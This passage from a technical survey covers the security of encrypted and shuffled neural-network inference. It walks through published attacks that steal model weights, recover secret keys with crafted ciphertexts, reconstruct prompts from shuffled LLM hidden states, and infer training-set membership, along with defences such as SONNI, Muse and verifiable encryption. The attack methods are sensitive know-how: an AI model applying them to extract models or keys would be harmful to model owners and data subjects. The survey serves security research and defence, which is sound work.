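| Random number multiplied | 28, 66 | The sign of each hidden value |
| Shuffled (Safhire) | 22, −4, with a little noise | Nothing |

Biswas and colleagues accept that a client can recover every weight exactly if there is no shuffling. They argue that with shuffling, the client learns at most the weights in an unknown order. A layer with 512 outputs has 512! possible orders, far too many to try. When the server also reverses an earlier shuffle, they expect the client to learn only a histogram of the layer's weights.

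They also appeal to differential privacy, which limits how much an output can reveal. The noise in the ciphertexts slightly blurs each value, and shuffling many of these values can make the privacy guarantee much stronger.

### Kim and Lee's attack

Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, an ESORICS paper, that this protection fails. Their attack relies on Safhire letting clients send any input. The client sends one input of all zeros, then d inputs that each have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The all-zero input leaves only the biases in the output, and each 1 picks out one column of weights.

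Suppose the two outputs in the example have biases of 5 and 2. The client sends three queries, then rounds and sorts what it decrypts:

| Query | True outputs | What the client decrypts | Rounded and sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5, 2 | 2.3, 4.8 | 2, 5 |
| (1, 0) | 8, 3 | 8.2, 2.9 | 3, 8 |
| (0, 1) | 3, 6 | 5.7, 3.4 | 3, 6 |

Shuffling the outputs differently for every query wouldn't help, because sorting them gives the same list whatever order the server put them in. The client can also remove the noise by rounding, since the outputs here are whole numbers and the noise has to stay below 0.5 for the client to compute correct answers.

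The client therefore recovers the sorted biases and, for each column, the sorted sums of weights and biases. If there are no biases, it gets the exact weights in every column. Kim and Lee prove that any attack needs at least d queries to recover all the column lists, since with fewer, some combination of inputs would remain untested.

The three queries don't show which numbers belong to the same output. The 3 and 8 could come from weights of 3 and 1 or from weights of −2 and 6. The second column also has two possibilities, so four matrices fit the results.

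In this small example, one more query is enough to identify the matrix, because only the true matrix gives 6 and 7 for the input (1, 1). The client still wouldn't know which output the company lists first, but it wouldn't need to, because reordering a network's hidden values doesn't change its answers as long as the next layer's weights follow the same order. This weakens the argument from 512! possible orders. Neither paper tests such an attack on a real network, where many weights are equal and matching them up would be harder.

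In later layers, the server reverses the previous shuffle before it computes, so the client can't tell which column its 1 will select. If the shuffle stays the same, d queries still cover every column once. If it changes each time, each query selects a column at random, and a layer with 576 inputs takes about 5,400 queries for a 95 percent chance of covering every column. Even then, the client learns a separate list for each column, which is more than the single histogram that Biswas and colleagues expected.

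### Why differential privacy doesn't help

A differential privacy guarantee says that two neighbouring inputs, x and x′, must produce similar outputs. For every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[output for x is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[output for x′ is in S] + δ

The guarantee is strong when ε and δ are small. But in the example, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the first output from 5 to 8. With noise below 0.5, the second query gives a value between 7.5 and 8.5, and the first query never does. If S is that range, the formula becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, so δ has to be at least 1, which leaves no meaningful guarantee for shuffling to strengthen.

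Kim and Lee add that this kind of differential privacy makes it hard to distinguish two inputs to the same model, but the company needs to stop clients from distinguishing two models that receive the same input.

Biswas and colleagues state their theorem only for outputs that already satisfy differential privacy, and they don't prove that Safhire's outputs do. They acknowledge that adding enough noise to guarantee differential privacy would make some decrypted values wrong. When Safhire gives exact answers, the secrecy of its model therefore depends on shuffling alone.

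### Tests on real networks

Kim and Lee tested the attack on a ResNet-20 with 21 convolutional layers and about 270,000 weights. They treated each convolution as a matrix, so the widest layer, with 64 channels and 3 × 3 kernels, had 576 inputs. Sending d + 1 queries to each layer, where d is its number of inputs, took 5,712 queries, and the attack recovered every sorted list with zero error. For comparison, they cite an earlier attack that used only final outputs and needed between about 370,000 and 3 million queries for networks with at most 100,000 weights.

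The queries ran under real encryption, but in the Concrete library rather than in Safhire's own code. This shouldn't matter much, because the proof depends only on the size of the noise. A more important difference is that Safhire shuffles all of an image's outputs together. That would seem to mix weights from different kernel positions, so a real client might need extra queries to separate them.

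In simulations without encryption, the attack also had zero error on eight larger image networks, which had 600 convolutional layers in total and up to 58 million weights each. It also worked on ViT-B/16, an image model built from the same kind of layers as language models.

The sorted lists are enough to identify a model. Kim and Lee trained 20 copies of ResNet-20 from different random starting points and could tell all of them apart. They also fine-tuned five of the copies in three ways each and matched all 15 fine-tuned models to the right original. A competitor could use the lists to discover that a company's secret model is an adapted version of a public one.

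The evidence that the lists help someone copy a model's behaviour is weaker. Adding leaked information to ordinary copying raised a student model's accuracy by up to 3.1 percentage points. But using information from an unrelated model instead worked nearly as well, so most of the gain probably didn't come from the leak.

In Kim and Lee's tests, adding enough noise to prevent identification of the model also made it much less accurate. Neural networks tolerate many small errors, so raising the noise to 100 times the rounding limit did not reduce ResNet-20's accuracy of 82.2 percent, but Kim and Lee could still identify all 20 models. At 1,000 times the limit, identification fell to chance, and accuracy fell to 59.0 percent. A client can also reduce the noise by repeating each query and averaging the results. At the higher noise level, five repeats reduced the average error from 0.92 to 0.38.

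### Shuffled hidden states in language models

Shuffling can also fail to protect the client's data. Several systems for language models give the party doing the computing shuffled hidden states, which are the numbers a model computes for each token. Pal, Choi and colleagues explain in *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* that fully cryptographic methods are still too slow for modern language models, so researchers replaced parts of them with statistical protection.

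*CENTAUR* (2024), which describes one of these systems, stated that no existing work had compromised shuffled results from such models. In *Hidden No More* (2025), Thomas, Zahran and colleagues presented an attack that reconstructs the prompt almost perfectly. According to Kim and Lee, this attack works against CENTAUR and two similar systems, STIP and PermLLM. Kim and Lee's own attack doesn't apply to these systems, because their clients don't receive the kind of shuffled layer output it needs.

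The weakness is the same as in Safhire, because shuffling a list of numbers doesn't change the numbers. A party that knows the model's weights can guess the first token, compute its hidden state, and check whether it contains the same values as the shuffled list by sorting both. It can then repeat this for each later token, because in most language models a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt would take at most 5 million guesses.

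Thomas and colleagues propose a replacement called Cascade, which splits the prompt among several machines so that none of them sees all the hidden states. They report that it withstands their attack and other published attacks. This is useful evidence, but CENTAUR's designers also relied on the fact that no attack had yet succeeded.

### Encrypting only part of the model

Another way to save time is to encrypt less. *PrivDNN* encrypts only a small set of "core neurons" without which the network performs badly. The data owner gets the rest of the network in plaintext. This reduces running time and memory use by up to 97 percent compared with encrypting the whole network.

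The data owner multiplies the encrypted neurons' outputs by a random value and sends them to the model owner, which decrypts and returns them. The data owner then removes the random value and continues in plaintext. The model owner sees only the disguised outputs. The data owner sees its own data, the network's architecture, all the unencrypted weights and the real outputs of the encrypted part.

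Those outputs could give away the encrypted weights. Suppose an encrypted neuron in the first layer applies a 3 × 3 kernel to an image with three colour channels, so it has 27 weights and perhaps a bias. If the data owner sees its output directly, each position in the image provides an equation in these unknowns. A 32 × 32 image has about a thousand positions, so one image could be enough to solve for all of them. Encrypting core neurons in two consecutive layers makes this harder, because the data owner sees only the combined result. PrivDNN assumes that the data owner doesn't have the company's training data, but solving these equations doesn't require training data.

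PrivDNN also uses CKKS, so the data owner could use the attack described in the previous section to recover the secret key and read the core neurons directly, unless the model owner adds enough noise when it decrypts.

### Encrypting only part of the input

A client can also encrypt only the sensitive part of an image, such as a face in a photograph. In *Encrypt What Matters*, Backour, Reyes and colleagues (2026) study when this saves time. The client tells the server where the sensitive region is and sends all the other pixels in plaintext. The server then computes as much as it can in plaintext. To compute 3·x1 − 2·x2 when x1 is encrypted and x2 is a visible 5, for example, it can compute −2·5 = −10 in plaintext and add that to an encrypted 3·x1. The final answer is the same as with full encryption.

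The saving depends on how quickly the encrypted region spreads. With 3 × 3 kernels, a region 32 pixels wide affects an area 34 pixels wide after one layer and 36 after two. If the kernels move one pixel at a time, a region m pixels wide grows to m + i(k − 1) after i layers with k × k kernels. Once the region covers the whole image, the remaining layers require as much computation as they would under full encryption.

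Backour and colleagues encrypted a 32 × 32 region of a 224 × 224 image, about 2 percent of the pixels. This cut the running time of a slimmed-down VGG-11 from 4,518 seconds to 251, an 18-fold speedup. The speedup was smaller for ResNet-18 (5.1-fold) and AlexNet (4.3-fold) because their early layers shrink the image sooner. Backour and colleagues predict no benefit for ViT-B/16, since its first attention layer combines information from every part of the image.

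The client sees only the final answer, so this method doesn't expose the model the way layer-by-layer decryption does. The server sees everything outside the encrypted region, along with the region's size and position. That may be acceptable for a face in a crowd, but if a hospital encrypts the area around a suspected tumour, the server learns where it is and roughly how large it might be. The surrounding tissue may also give clues about what the region contains. The hospital could hide more by encrypting a larger region, but a 56 × 56 region cut VGG-11's speedup from 18 times to 9.

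## Parties that break the protocol

Kim and Lee's client followed Safhire's protocol. Parties that break a protocol can often learn much more, even from systems with security proofs.

Most of those proofs cover only semi-honest parties, so the simulator reproduces what a party would see if everyone followed the protocol. If one party sends a different message, the honest party's reply may reveal information that the proof does not cover. The risk is greatest when the honest party holds a key, because it may decrypt a ciphertext it was not meant to decrypt.

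### Returning the model in place of the answer

In Chen and colleagues' multi-key protocol, the company sends the hospital a partial decryption of whatever result the server produces.

Sperling and Kulkarni call their attack on this protocol the Silver Platter attack. The server skips the computation and returns the encrypted model. The company can't tell the encrypted model from an encrypted result, so it helps the hospital decrypt the company's parameters.

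This takes little work in the toy multi-key scheme. Suppose the company's encrypted 3, (938, 0, 530) in the three-part form, is one of its weights. To disguise the 0, the server adds an encryption of zero under the hospital's key, (301, 100), which gives (239, 100, 530). The company's partial decryption is 364, as before. The hospital, whose key is 7, computes 239 + 100·7 + 364 = 1303, which wraps to 303, and reads the weight as 3.

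Separate keys don't prevent this, because the company uses its key exactly as the protocol requires. *HE-OFT* proves that the problem is general. If a key holder could refuse to decrypt certain ciphertexts based on their contents, it could tell encryptions of different messages apart, which semantic security rules out. A key holder that helps decrypt real answers will therefore help decrypt stolen parameters just as often, unless it has other evidence of where the ciphertext came from.

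The company could ask to inspect the decrypted result before the hospital sees it, but the result is private medical information. A dishonest company could also have the server return the patient's record instead of the result, then read the record during the inspection.

Another option is to repeat the computation. The server's work in *HE-OFT* involves no randomness, so anyone with the same encrypted inputs and evaluation keys can rerun it and compare the ciphertexts bit by bit. The checker would have to do this for every query, because with four classes the whole secret part of the model fits in one ciphertext, and one unchecked request could reveal it. A company that rented a server to avoid doing the computation would gain little from this defence.

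### SONNI's hidden checks

Sperling and Kulkarni's defence, SONNI, hides test computations among the real ones:

1. The hospital encrypts its record, leaves some slots empty and sends the ciphertext to the company.
2. The company fills the empty slots with secret test inputs and shuffles all the slots. It arranges its encrypted parameters to match, with a random function of the same form as the model for the test slots.
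3. The server computes on every slot and sends the result to both parties.
4. The company multiplies each slot by a secret random number between −1 and 1 and sends its partial decryption. The hospital can now read the results, but only in this disguised form.
5. The hospital rounds the disguised test results to remove the CKKS noise. It sends the company a hash of them, which is a short fingerprint that is hard to reverse.
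6. The company knows what the test results should be, so it can compute the same hash. If the two match, it reveals the random numbers and the hospital recovers its answer. Otherwise, it stops.

A server that replaces a real result with a stolen parameter has to avoid the test slots. Sperling and Kulkarni calculate that, with d real slots and m test slots, the server's chance of stealing k parameters is at most (d/(d + m))ᵏ, plus the negligible chance of breaking the encryption or the hash.

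The main example is a model with 32,768 parameters and ciphertexts with 1,024 slots. Using two slots for tests reduces capacity by 0.2 percent and lowers the server's chance of stealing the whole model to 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸, assuming the server steals one parameter per query and the company stops after the first failed check.

The same formula gives much weaker protection against smaller thefts:

| Parameters stolen | Chance of success with two test slots |
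|---|---|
| 10 | 98% |
| 328 (1 percent of the model) | 53% |
| 16,384 (half the model) | 1.23 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 32,768 (the whole model) | 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸ |

Sperling and Kulkarni argue that losing a few parameters does little harm and that a commercial server operator wouldn't risk its reputation to steal them. For a company that disagrees, they suggest 512 test slots, which cut the chance of stealing ten parameters to about 0.09 percent but use half of every ciphertext.

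### Can the server avoid the test slots?

These figures assume that the server has to guess which slots contain tests, but it may be able to treat those slots differently without reading them. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) demonstrates this against two other systems with hidden checks, VERITAS and vADDG. The server isolates the check values while they are still encrypted, keeps them correct and forges the rest.

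SONNI seems vulnerable to a similar attack, because the hospital chooses the inputs for the real slots. In this example, which neither paper tests, a dishonest hospital puts 1,000 in each of its slots, while the company's test inputs are between −1 and 1. The encrypted parameters for the four slots are 5, 2, 3 and 4.

| | Real slot | Test slot | Real slot | Real slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1,000 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
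| Divided by 1,000 | 1 | 0.0004 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplied by the parameters | 5 | 0.0008 | 3 | 4 |

The server adds the last row to the honest result. The test slot changes by only 0.0008, which the rounding in step 5 would usually hide. The hospital can learn the honest result by sending the same record in a normal query, then subtract it from the altered result to get 5, 3 and 4. The company could choose test inputs from a wider range, but it can't check whether the hospital's inputs are in that range.

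The hospital has to know which slots to hash, so it could tell the server where the tests were. The company therefore has to use a new shuffle for every query and send newly arranged parameters each time, instead of uploading its model once.

The disguise in step 4 also leaks some information about the parameters. If the server returns a full ciphertext of parameters, the company will detect the theft, but by then the hospital has every parameter multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. From these products, the hospital can tell which parameters are zero and work out a minimum size for each of the others.

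The hash may not protect the hospital either. Sperling and Kulkarni acknowledge that a server working with the company could move the patient's result into the test slots, which would make the hospital send a hash of it. They argue that the company would still have to break the hash to learn the result. But the company knows the random numbers, so if a rounded score has only 1,000 possible values, the company can hash them all and see which one matches.

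Sperling and Kulkarni also note that SONNI doesn't support rotations, which many encrypted networks need for weighted sums. They add that a failed check doesn't show who cheated, so a dishonest client could send a wrong hash to get an honest server blacklisted.

### Clients that alter their shares

A malicious client can also steal a model without the server's help. In *Muse* (2021), Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues attack systems that use masking between layers, as Gazelle does. Masking hides the intermediate values from the client but doesn't stop the client from changing them.

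In the earlier two-by-two example, the layer's true outputs were −4 and 22, and the hospital put the masked values 33 and 3 into the garbled circuit. A dishonest hospital can add 20 to both values first and subtract 20 from what comes out:

| Step | Honest client | Dishonest client |
|---|---|---|
| Client's input to the circuit | 33, 3 | 53, 23 |
| After the circuit removes the mask | −4, 22 | 16, 42 |
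| After ReLU | 0, 22 | 16, 42 |
| After the circuit adds the new mask | 58, 12 | 74, 32 |
| What the client encrypts | 58, 12 | 54, 12 |
| What the next layer receives | 0, 22 | −4, 22 |

ReLU should have replaced −4 with 0, but the client's shift made it positive, so ReLU left it unchanged. The server can't detect this because masked values look random with or without the shift. If the client does the same at every layer, the whole network becomes linear, and its weights are much easier to work out.

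The client can also choose what a layer receives. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) points out that a large negative shift forces ReLU to output 0, after which the client can add any number. It could, for example, give the last layer an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, then subtract the biases from the final scores to get one column of weights. After recovering the last layer, the client can work backwards through the network.

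Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that their attack needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only a model's answers. They add in their conference slides that it recovers the weights exactly and that the number of queries depends on the number of parameters, not the depth of the network. Chen and Fan estimate that the attack needs one query for every n parameters in a network with n classes. By that estimate, a network with 270,000 weights and ten classes would take about 27,000 queries.

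Returning only a class label makes the attack harder but doesn't stop it. Chen and Fan's method first finds an input for which two classes are exactly tied. The client then shifts one hidden value and checks whether the classes are still tied. If the value is −4, adding 3 has no effect, because ReLU still outputs 0. Adding 5 changes the output and breaks the tie. The client narrows down the point where the tie breaks, which reveals that the value is −4. For a positive value, the client subtracts a number before ReLU and adds it back afterwards, which has no effect until the number is larger than the value.

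Once the client knows a layer's inputs and outputs, it can solve for the weights. On ResNet-18, an image network, this took fewer than 50 queries per parameter on average, with an average error below 0.03 percent. At 50 queries each, 270,000 weights would take 13.5 million queries, so limiting queries would work much better against this attack than against the one that uses scores.

### Making clients use the right shares

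Muse, the system that Lehmkuhl and colleagues built in response, attaches a tag to each of the client's shares. Suppose the server picks two secret numbers, 6 and 17, and arithmetic wraps around at 100. The tag for the share 33 is 6·33 + 17 = 215, which wraps to 15. If the client changes the share to 53, the tag has to be 35. The client can't calculate that without knowing the 6, and in a real system the numbers are too large to guess. The client gets the labels it needs to run the garbled circuit only if its share and tag match.

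Once a query arrives, Muse is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than an equivalent semi-honest system and uses 1.4 times as much communication. But it does most of its cryptographic work in advance, and the slides show that this preparation takes about 20 times as much communication. *SIMC 2.0* reports that Muse uses at least 15 times the resources overall of Delphi, the semi-honest system on which it is based. Muse is still 13.4 to 21 times faster than earlier protocols that protect against malicious clients.

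Later systems have reduced this overhead. SIMC, by Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, uses 23 to 29 times less communication than Muse and runs up to 11.4 times faster. *SIMC 2.0* is 2.3 to 4.3 times faster than SIMC on complete networks, partly because it uses the garbled circuit only to find each value's sign and computes the rest of ReLU more efficiently. *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) replaces garbled circuits altogether and reports up to 94 percent less communication than SIMC and up to 43 percent less delay.

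Fang and colleagues also warn that SIMC could leak hidden values if developers optimised it with reusable garbled circuits, which keep the same labels for several inputs. A client could then match labels to values and solve for each layer's weights. In a test on one layer, the mean squared error of the recovered weights was below 0.0001. The attack does not apply to SIMC as designed.

A system that runs entirely under homomorphic encryption avoids the share-shifting attack, because the client has no intermediate shares to alter. But the client can still send badly formed ciphertexts. For example, if they contain more noise than the server expects, the noise flooding that should hide the model may be too weak. *HE-OFT*'s proof of privacy against malicious clients assumes that each upload and query comes with a proof that it is well formed, but the system doesn't include such proofs. Viand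 and colleagues expect them to be impractical for most uses.

### Wrong answers

The hospital also depends on the other parties to compute the right answer. A server could save money by running a smaller model or returning random results. In a multi-key system, the model owner alone could change the answer. In the toy scheme, if the company added 100 to its partial decryption, the hospital would read a number 1 too high.

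The hospital can test the service with records whose correct classifications it already knows. In *Fusion*, Dong, Weng and colleagues mix such samples with real queries. The server can't tell them apart, so it can't use a good model only for the tests. This works well against a server that always uses a poor model, but one that cheats on one query in a thousand would probably go undetected.

### Crafted ciphertexts and the client's reaction

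A malicious server can also send wrong answers to attack the hospital's secret key. Viand and colleagues give an example for an early encryption scheme, in which the ciphertext (0, 1) decrypts to the key itself. In the toy single-key scheme, which scales messages by 100, the equivalent is (0, 100). The hospital computes 0 + 100·7 = 700 and reads 7, which is its key. If it reports this answer to the server, the server can decrypt all the hospital's records.

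The hospital could easily spot (0, 100), but the server can disguise it by adding an encryption of zero. The server can also use the evaluation keys, which in many schemes are encryptions of values calculated from the secret key and look like any other ciphertexts.

The server doesn't even need to see the decrypted answer. Suppose the only valid answers are 0 and 1, and the hospital repeats any query that gives something else. The server encrypts 1 with noise 3, then adds a number to the second part of the ciphertext, which the hospital multiplies by its key:

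| Number added | Hospital decrypts | Hospital reads | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 103 + 6·7 = 145 | 1 | None |
| 7 | 103 + 7·7 = 152 | 2 | Repeats the query |

Rounding fails when the noise reaches 50, so the server knows that 3 + 6·s is less than 50 and that 3 + 7·s is at least 50. The only whole number s that satisfies both is 7. Real keys have thousands of coefficients, so an attacker needs many more queries, but each reaction can reveal a little more about the key.

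This differs from Li and Micciancio's attack on CKKS, in which everyone follows the protocol but someone shares a decrypted answer. Here the hospital can keep every answer private and still leak its key by complaining. Viand and colleagues argue that clients often can't avoid this, because most applications involve repeated queries and a client has to respond somehow when a result makes no sense.

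When the client helps with every layer, the server has more opportunities to send crafted ciphertexts. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* assumes the server doesn't alter ciphertexts to probe the client, and places malicious servers out of scope. This is a serious gap for a service handling DNA, since a leaked key could expose sequences that a patient can't replace.

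### What verifiable encryption adds

In verifiable homomorphic encryption, the server returns a proof that it computed the encrypted result correctly from the client's input. If the proof fails, the client rejects the result without decrypting it, so the rejection reveals nothing about the key.

A proof of correct computation isn't enough when the server supplies secret weights. If the agreed function is a weighted sum plus a bias, the server could set all the weights to 0 and use a harmful value as the bias. Its proof would still be valid, even though the server had chosen the output. Very large weights can also be dangerous because they may cause the noise to overflow.

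Viand and colleagues combine ordinary homomorphic encryption with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the client verify that suitable weights exist without seeing them. They also require the proof to show that the server's inputs are in a safe range. Their security definition covers an attacker who can see decryptions of any result that passes the check.

Such a proof could also stop the Silver Platter attack. Before helping to decrypt a ciphertext, the company would check that it came from running the model on a record. *HE-OFT* lists this as a possible defence but doesn't implement it.

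The client may also want proof that the server is using the model it advertised. Without it, the server could pass a test with a good model and then switch to a worse one. Viand and colleagues suggest that the server first publish a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The client then tests the model, and every later proof must show that the server used the committed weights.

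### The cost of a proof

The main obstacle to proving that the server computed correctly is speed. Most proof systems do arithmetic modulo one large prime, often 254 bits long. Homomorphic encryption uses different moduli and polynomials with thousands of coefficients, so the proof has to reproduce that arithmetic. Proving that each number was wrapped around correctly takes the server a lot of computation.

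Viand and colleagues reduce this overhead by letting numbers grow before wrapping them. With a 60-bit encryption modulus, about four multiplications fit within 254 bits, so the proof needs only a quarter as many wrapping steps. Splitting the modulus into two 30-bit parts halves the overhead again, for an eightfold reduction in total.

Proving a computation is still slow compared with performing it. In *BioZKFHE* (2026), a system for matching encrypted biometric data, the server divides the proof of a multiplication into pieces. A piece of size 128 takes 46.9 milliseconds to prove, and one of size 512 takes 170.8. A polynomial with 8,192 coefficients would need 16 of the larger pieces, or about 2.7 seconds without parallel processing. Chen and colleagues' single-key multiplication took 59 milliseconds, though the comparison is rough because the two systems use different hardware and settings.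 A neural network needs a great many such operations, so the proving time would add up.

A trusted execution environment is a faster alternative. The server runs the encrypted computation inside it, and the hardware certifies that the server ran the right program. The records stay encrypted inside the hardware, so a leak from it wouldn't expose them. Viand and colleagues note that attackers have had more success at reading secrets from such hardware than at forging its certificates. *Retained Encrypted Search with Certified Split Joins* (2026) describes Argos, a system of this kind that checks results before decryption and separates that check from holding the secret key. The client still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

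### Why a proof doesn't hide the model

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the weights, but the client also receives the ciphertext, whose noise can still leak information about them. Viand and colleagues treat the privacy of the server's inputs as a separate property, and their construction needs an encryption scheme that already has circuit privacy. They also assume that the client creates its keys and ciphertexts honestly.

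Most verification methods also require both parties to know the function, which includes the model's architecture. The server could hide the architecture by running a universal circuit, a general-purpose computation that takes it as another secret input. Viand and colleagues consider this too slow for most applications.

The defences can also conflict. Checking a computation by repeating it works only if the server adds no randomness, but noise flooding depends on randomness that the client doesn't know. A server that uses both flooding and proofs has to prove that it added suitable noise without revealing the noise.

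## What the answer itself reveals

Even if the server computes honestly, nobody colludes and the noise in each ciphertext hides the weights, the hospital can still learn about the model from the company's answers.

The trusted-party definition doesn't count what the answers reveal as leakage. The simulator gets the answers too, so the definition permits whatever the hospital can work out from them. If five answers are enough to rebuild a model, a protocol that delivers them can still be proven secure.

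The distinction helps a company choose a remedy. It has to fix the encryption if the weights leak through noise, but if they leak through answers, it has to change what it returns or how often. It can also make that change part of the function that the trusted party computes, for example by returning a noisy score, and the proof then covers the new function. But the distinction is a poor guide to risk, because a company whose model has been copied is just as badly off if the copy came from permitted output.

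### Solving for a small model

The weighted sum from the first section had weights of (2, 5, 1, 4). Suppose the company adds a bias of 10. A client can find all five numbers with five queries:

| Record | Score | What the client learns |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | The bias is 10 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 12 | The first weight is 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 15 | The second weight is 5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 11 | The third weight is 1 |
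| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 14 | The fourth weight is 4 |

As with a single layer of a network, a client can recover a logistic regression model with d features from d + 1 queries, and ordinary patient records work as queries. The model turns the score z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), but the client can reverse this with z = ln(p/(1 − p)) and solve the same linear equations. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers first extracted logistic regression models exactly in 2016.

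Returning only a label slows the client down but doesn't stop it. Suppose the company reports "ill" when the score is above 20. The client raises one feature at a time until the label changes, keeping the others at zero. This happens at 5 for the first feature, 2 for the second, 10 for the third and 2.5 for the fourth. Dividing 1 by each of these gives 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, which are in the same proportions as the weights. The client can then predict every label, though not the scores. Ten queries can shrink the range containing each changeover point by a factor of about 1,000, so the attack takes about 40 queries instead of five.

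### Extracting neural networks

A neural network with ReLU consists of linear pieces. Each hidden neuron is either off, with an output of 0, or on. As long as no neuron switches on or off, each score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(2·x1 − x2 − 4) and the network adds 3 times the result to its score. While the neuron is off, it contributes nothing. Once it is on, raising x1 by 1 adds 6 to the score and raising x2 by 1 subtracts 3. A client that measures the slopes on both sides of the point where the neuron turns on finds a difference of (6, −3), which is proportional to the neuron's weights, (2, −1). The client still has to work out which side is "on". It can then account for the first layer's effect and repeat the process on the next layer.

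A client that receives only labels can't measure these slopes, so it follows the boundary between two classes and looks for bends, which occur where a neuron switches on or off.

Attacks that use scores have only recently reached deeper networks. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that earlier work had reached at most three layers and presents methods for going further.

Attacks that use only labels have also improved quickly. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first one that could in theory reproduce a ReLU network exactly. It took several hours for a network with 100,000 parameters. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) points out that the test networks had at most four hidden neurons and that the running time grew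 exponentially. The attack in that paper takes polynomial time, but its tests on trained networks used information from inside the model for some steps.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out every step using only labels. Their networks had 16 neurons in each hidden layer and classified small images of digits or clothing:

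| Images | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| Digits | 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Clothing | 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 100.0% |
| Clothing | 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

Ito and colleagues measured agreement on random inputs, so the copies might do better or worse on real images. The attack assumes that the client knows the architecture, can send any input and receives answers computed with high precision.

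The client may not need to know a convolutional network's architecture beforehand. A convolutional neuron has nonzero weights only for the pixels under its kernel, so the positions of those weights reveal the kernel's size. Liu and colleagues used such patterns to recover the architecture of every network they tested, from scores or from labels. A company that pads its ciphertexts to hide the model's shape could still reveal it through the answers.

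There is still a large gap between these attacks and the networks that companies sell. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple networks, so they don't apply to its larger convolutional models with 16-bit arithmetic. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) shows that a single neuron that is almost always on can block a label-only attack. Finding inputs that switch the neuron off becomes exponentially harder with depth, so the paper instead estimates the neuron's contribution from the inputs at which neurons in the next layer switch. For language models, *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) deals with one block, whereas DNAGPT has 12.

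Encrypted networks often replace ReLU with a polynomial such as x², which has no bends to find but isn't necessarily safer. In a network with one hidden layer of squares, each output is a quadratic function of the inputs, and each score gives a linear equation for its coefficients. With 784 inputs, each output has 308,505 coefficients, so that many sufficiently precise scores would determine it completely. With two such layers, the same simple method would take about 16 billion scores.

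### Counting queries that nobody can read

A company that can read its queries might notice an attack if the inputs look nothing like patient records, or if a client sends many that are almost identical. Encryption hides both signs. The company could check under encryption that each feature is in a normal range and return 0 if it isn't, but comparisons under encryption are slow, and the check would miss some attacks that use ordinary records.

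In the Zama forum thread, a user called luis told nmain that the server can still limit queries because each client supplies its own evaluation key. nmain replied that query-based attacks seemed "reasonably easy to prevent for complex models".

The extraction results suggest that a query limit can protect a model from exact copying when clients receive only labels. At 1,000 queries a day, the smaller attack by Ito and colleagues would take more than 14,000 years. The limit is much weaker when clients receive scores. At the same rate, the attack on final answers that Kim and Lee used for comparison would take one to eight years, and a client with ten accounts could finish in a tenth of that time. No practical limit would protect a linear model with four features.

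The query limit also has to count records rather than ciphertexts, because a single batch can contain 8,192 queries if the layout gives each record its own slot.

A limit based on today's best attack is risky because attacks improve. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, note that a label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes. At 32 bits per parameter, the smaller network in the table has about 433,000 bits of parameters, which could in principle fit into 130,000 labels. The known attack uses about 40,000 times as many. A better attack may not exist, but the amount of information in a label doesn't rule one out.

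A competitor may also be satisfied with a model that usually gives the same answers. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues emphasise that such agreement doesn't show that an attacker has recovered the parameters. Even approximate copying was hard in their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their copies agreed with the originals on only 56 and 58 percent of images, even with access to information from inside the model.

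### Who was in the training data?

Answers can also reveal something about the people whose records the company used for training. *Inference Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) defines membership inference as an attack that uses a model to find out whether a particular record was in its training set. If a hospital trained the model on brain tumour scans, a positive result for someone's scan suggests that they were a patient there.

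The attack works because models often give higher confidence scores on records they were trained on. If a model usually gives its top class 99 percent for training records and 80 percent for others, an attacker can guess "member" whenever the figure is above 90 percent. In a more elaborate version, the attacker trains several imitation models, called shadow models, on similar data. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so it can use the shadow models' scores to train a classifier to recognise members.

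Limiting queries does little to prevent this, because an attacker needs only one query per person.

Secure inference systems often approximate softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities, but the resulting errors do not reliably hide whether a record was in the training data. In *SIGuard*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the approximations from four systems. Half the records they tested were from the training data, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. On Location30, a dataset of places people visited, the best attack was right 99.06 percent of the time with CrypTen's approximation and 99.26 percent with exact softmax. On CIFAR-10, SecureML's cruder approximation raised the best attack's accuracy from 60.48 to 86.56 percent.

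### SIGuard

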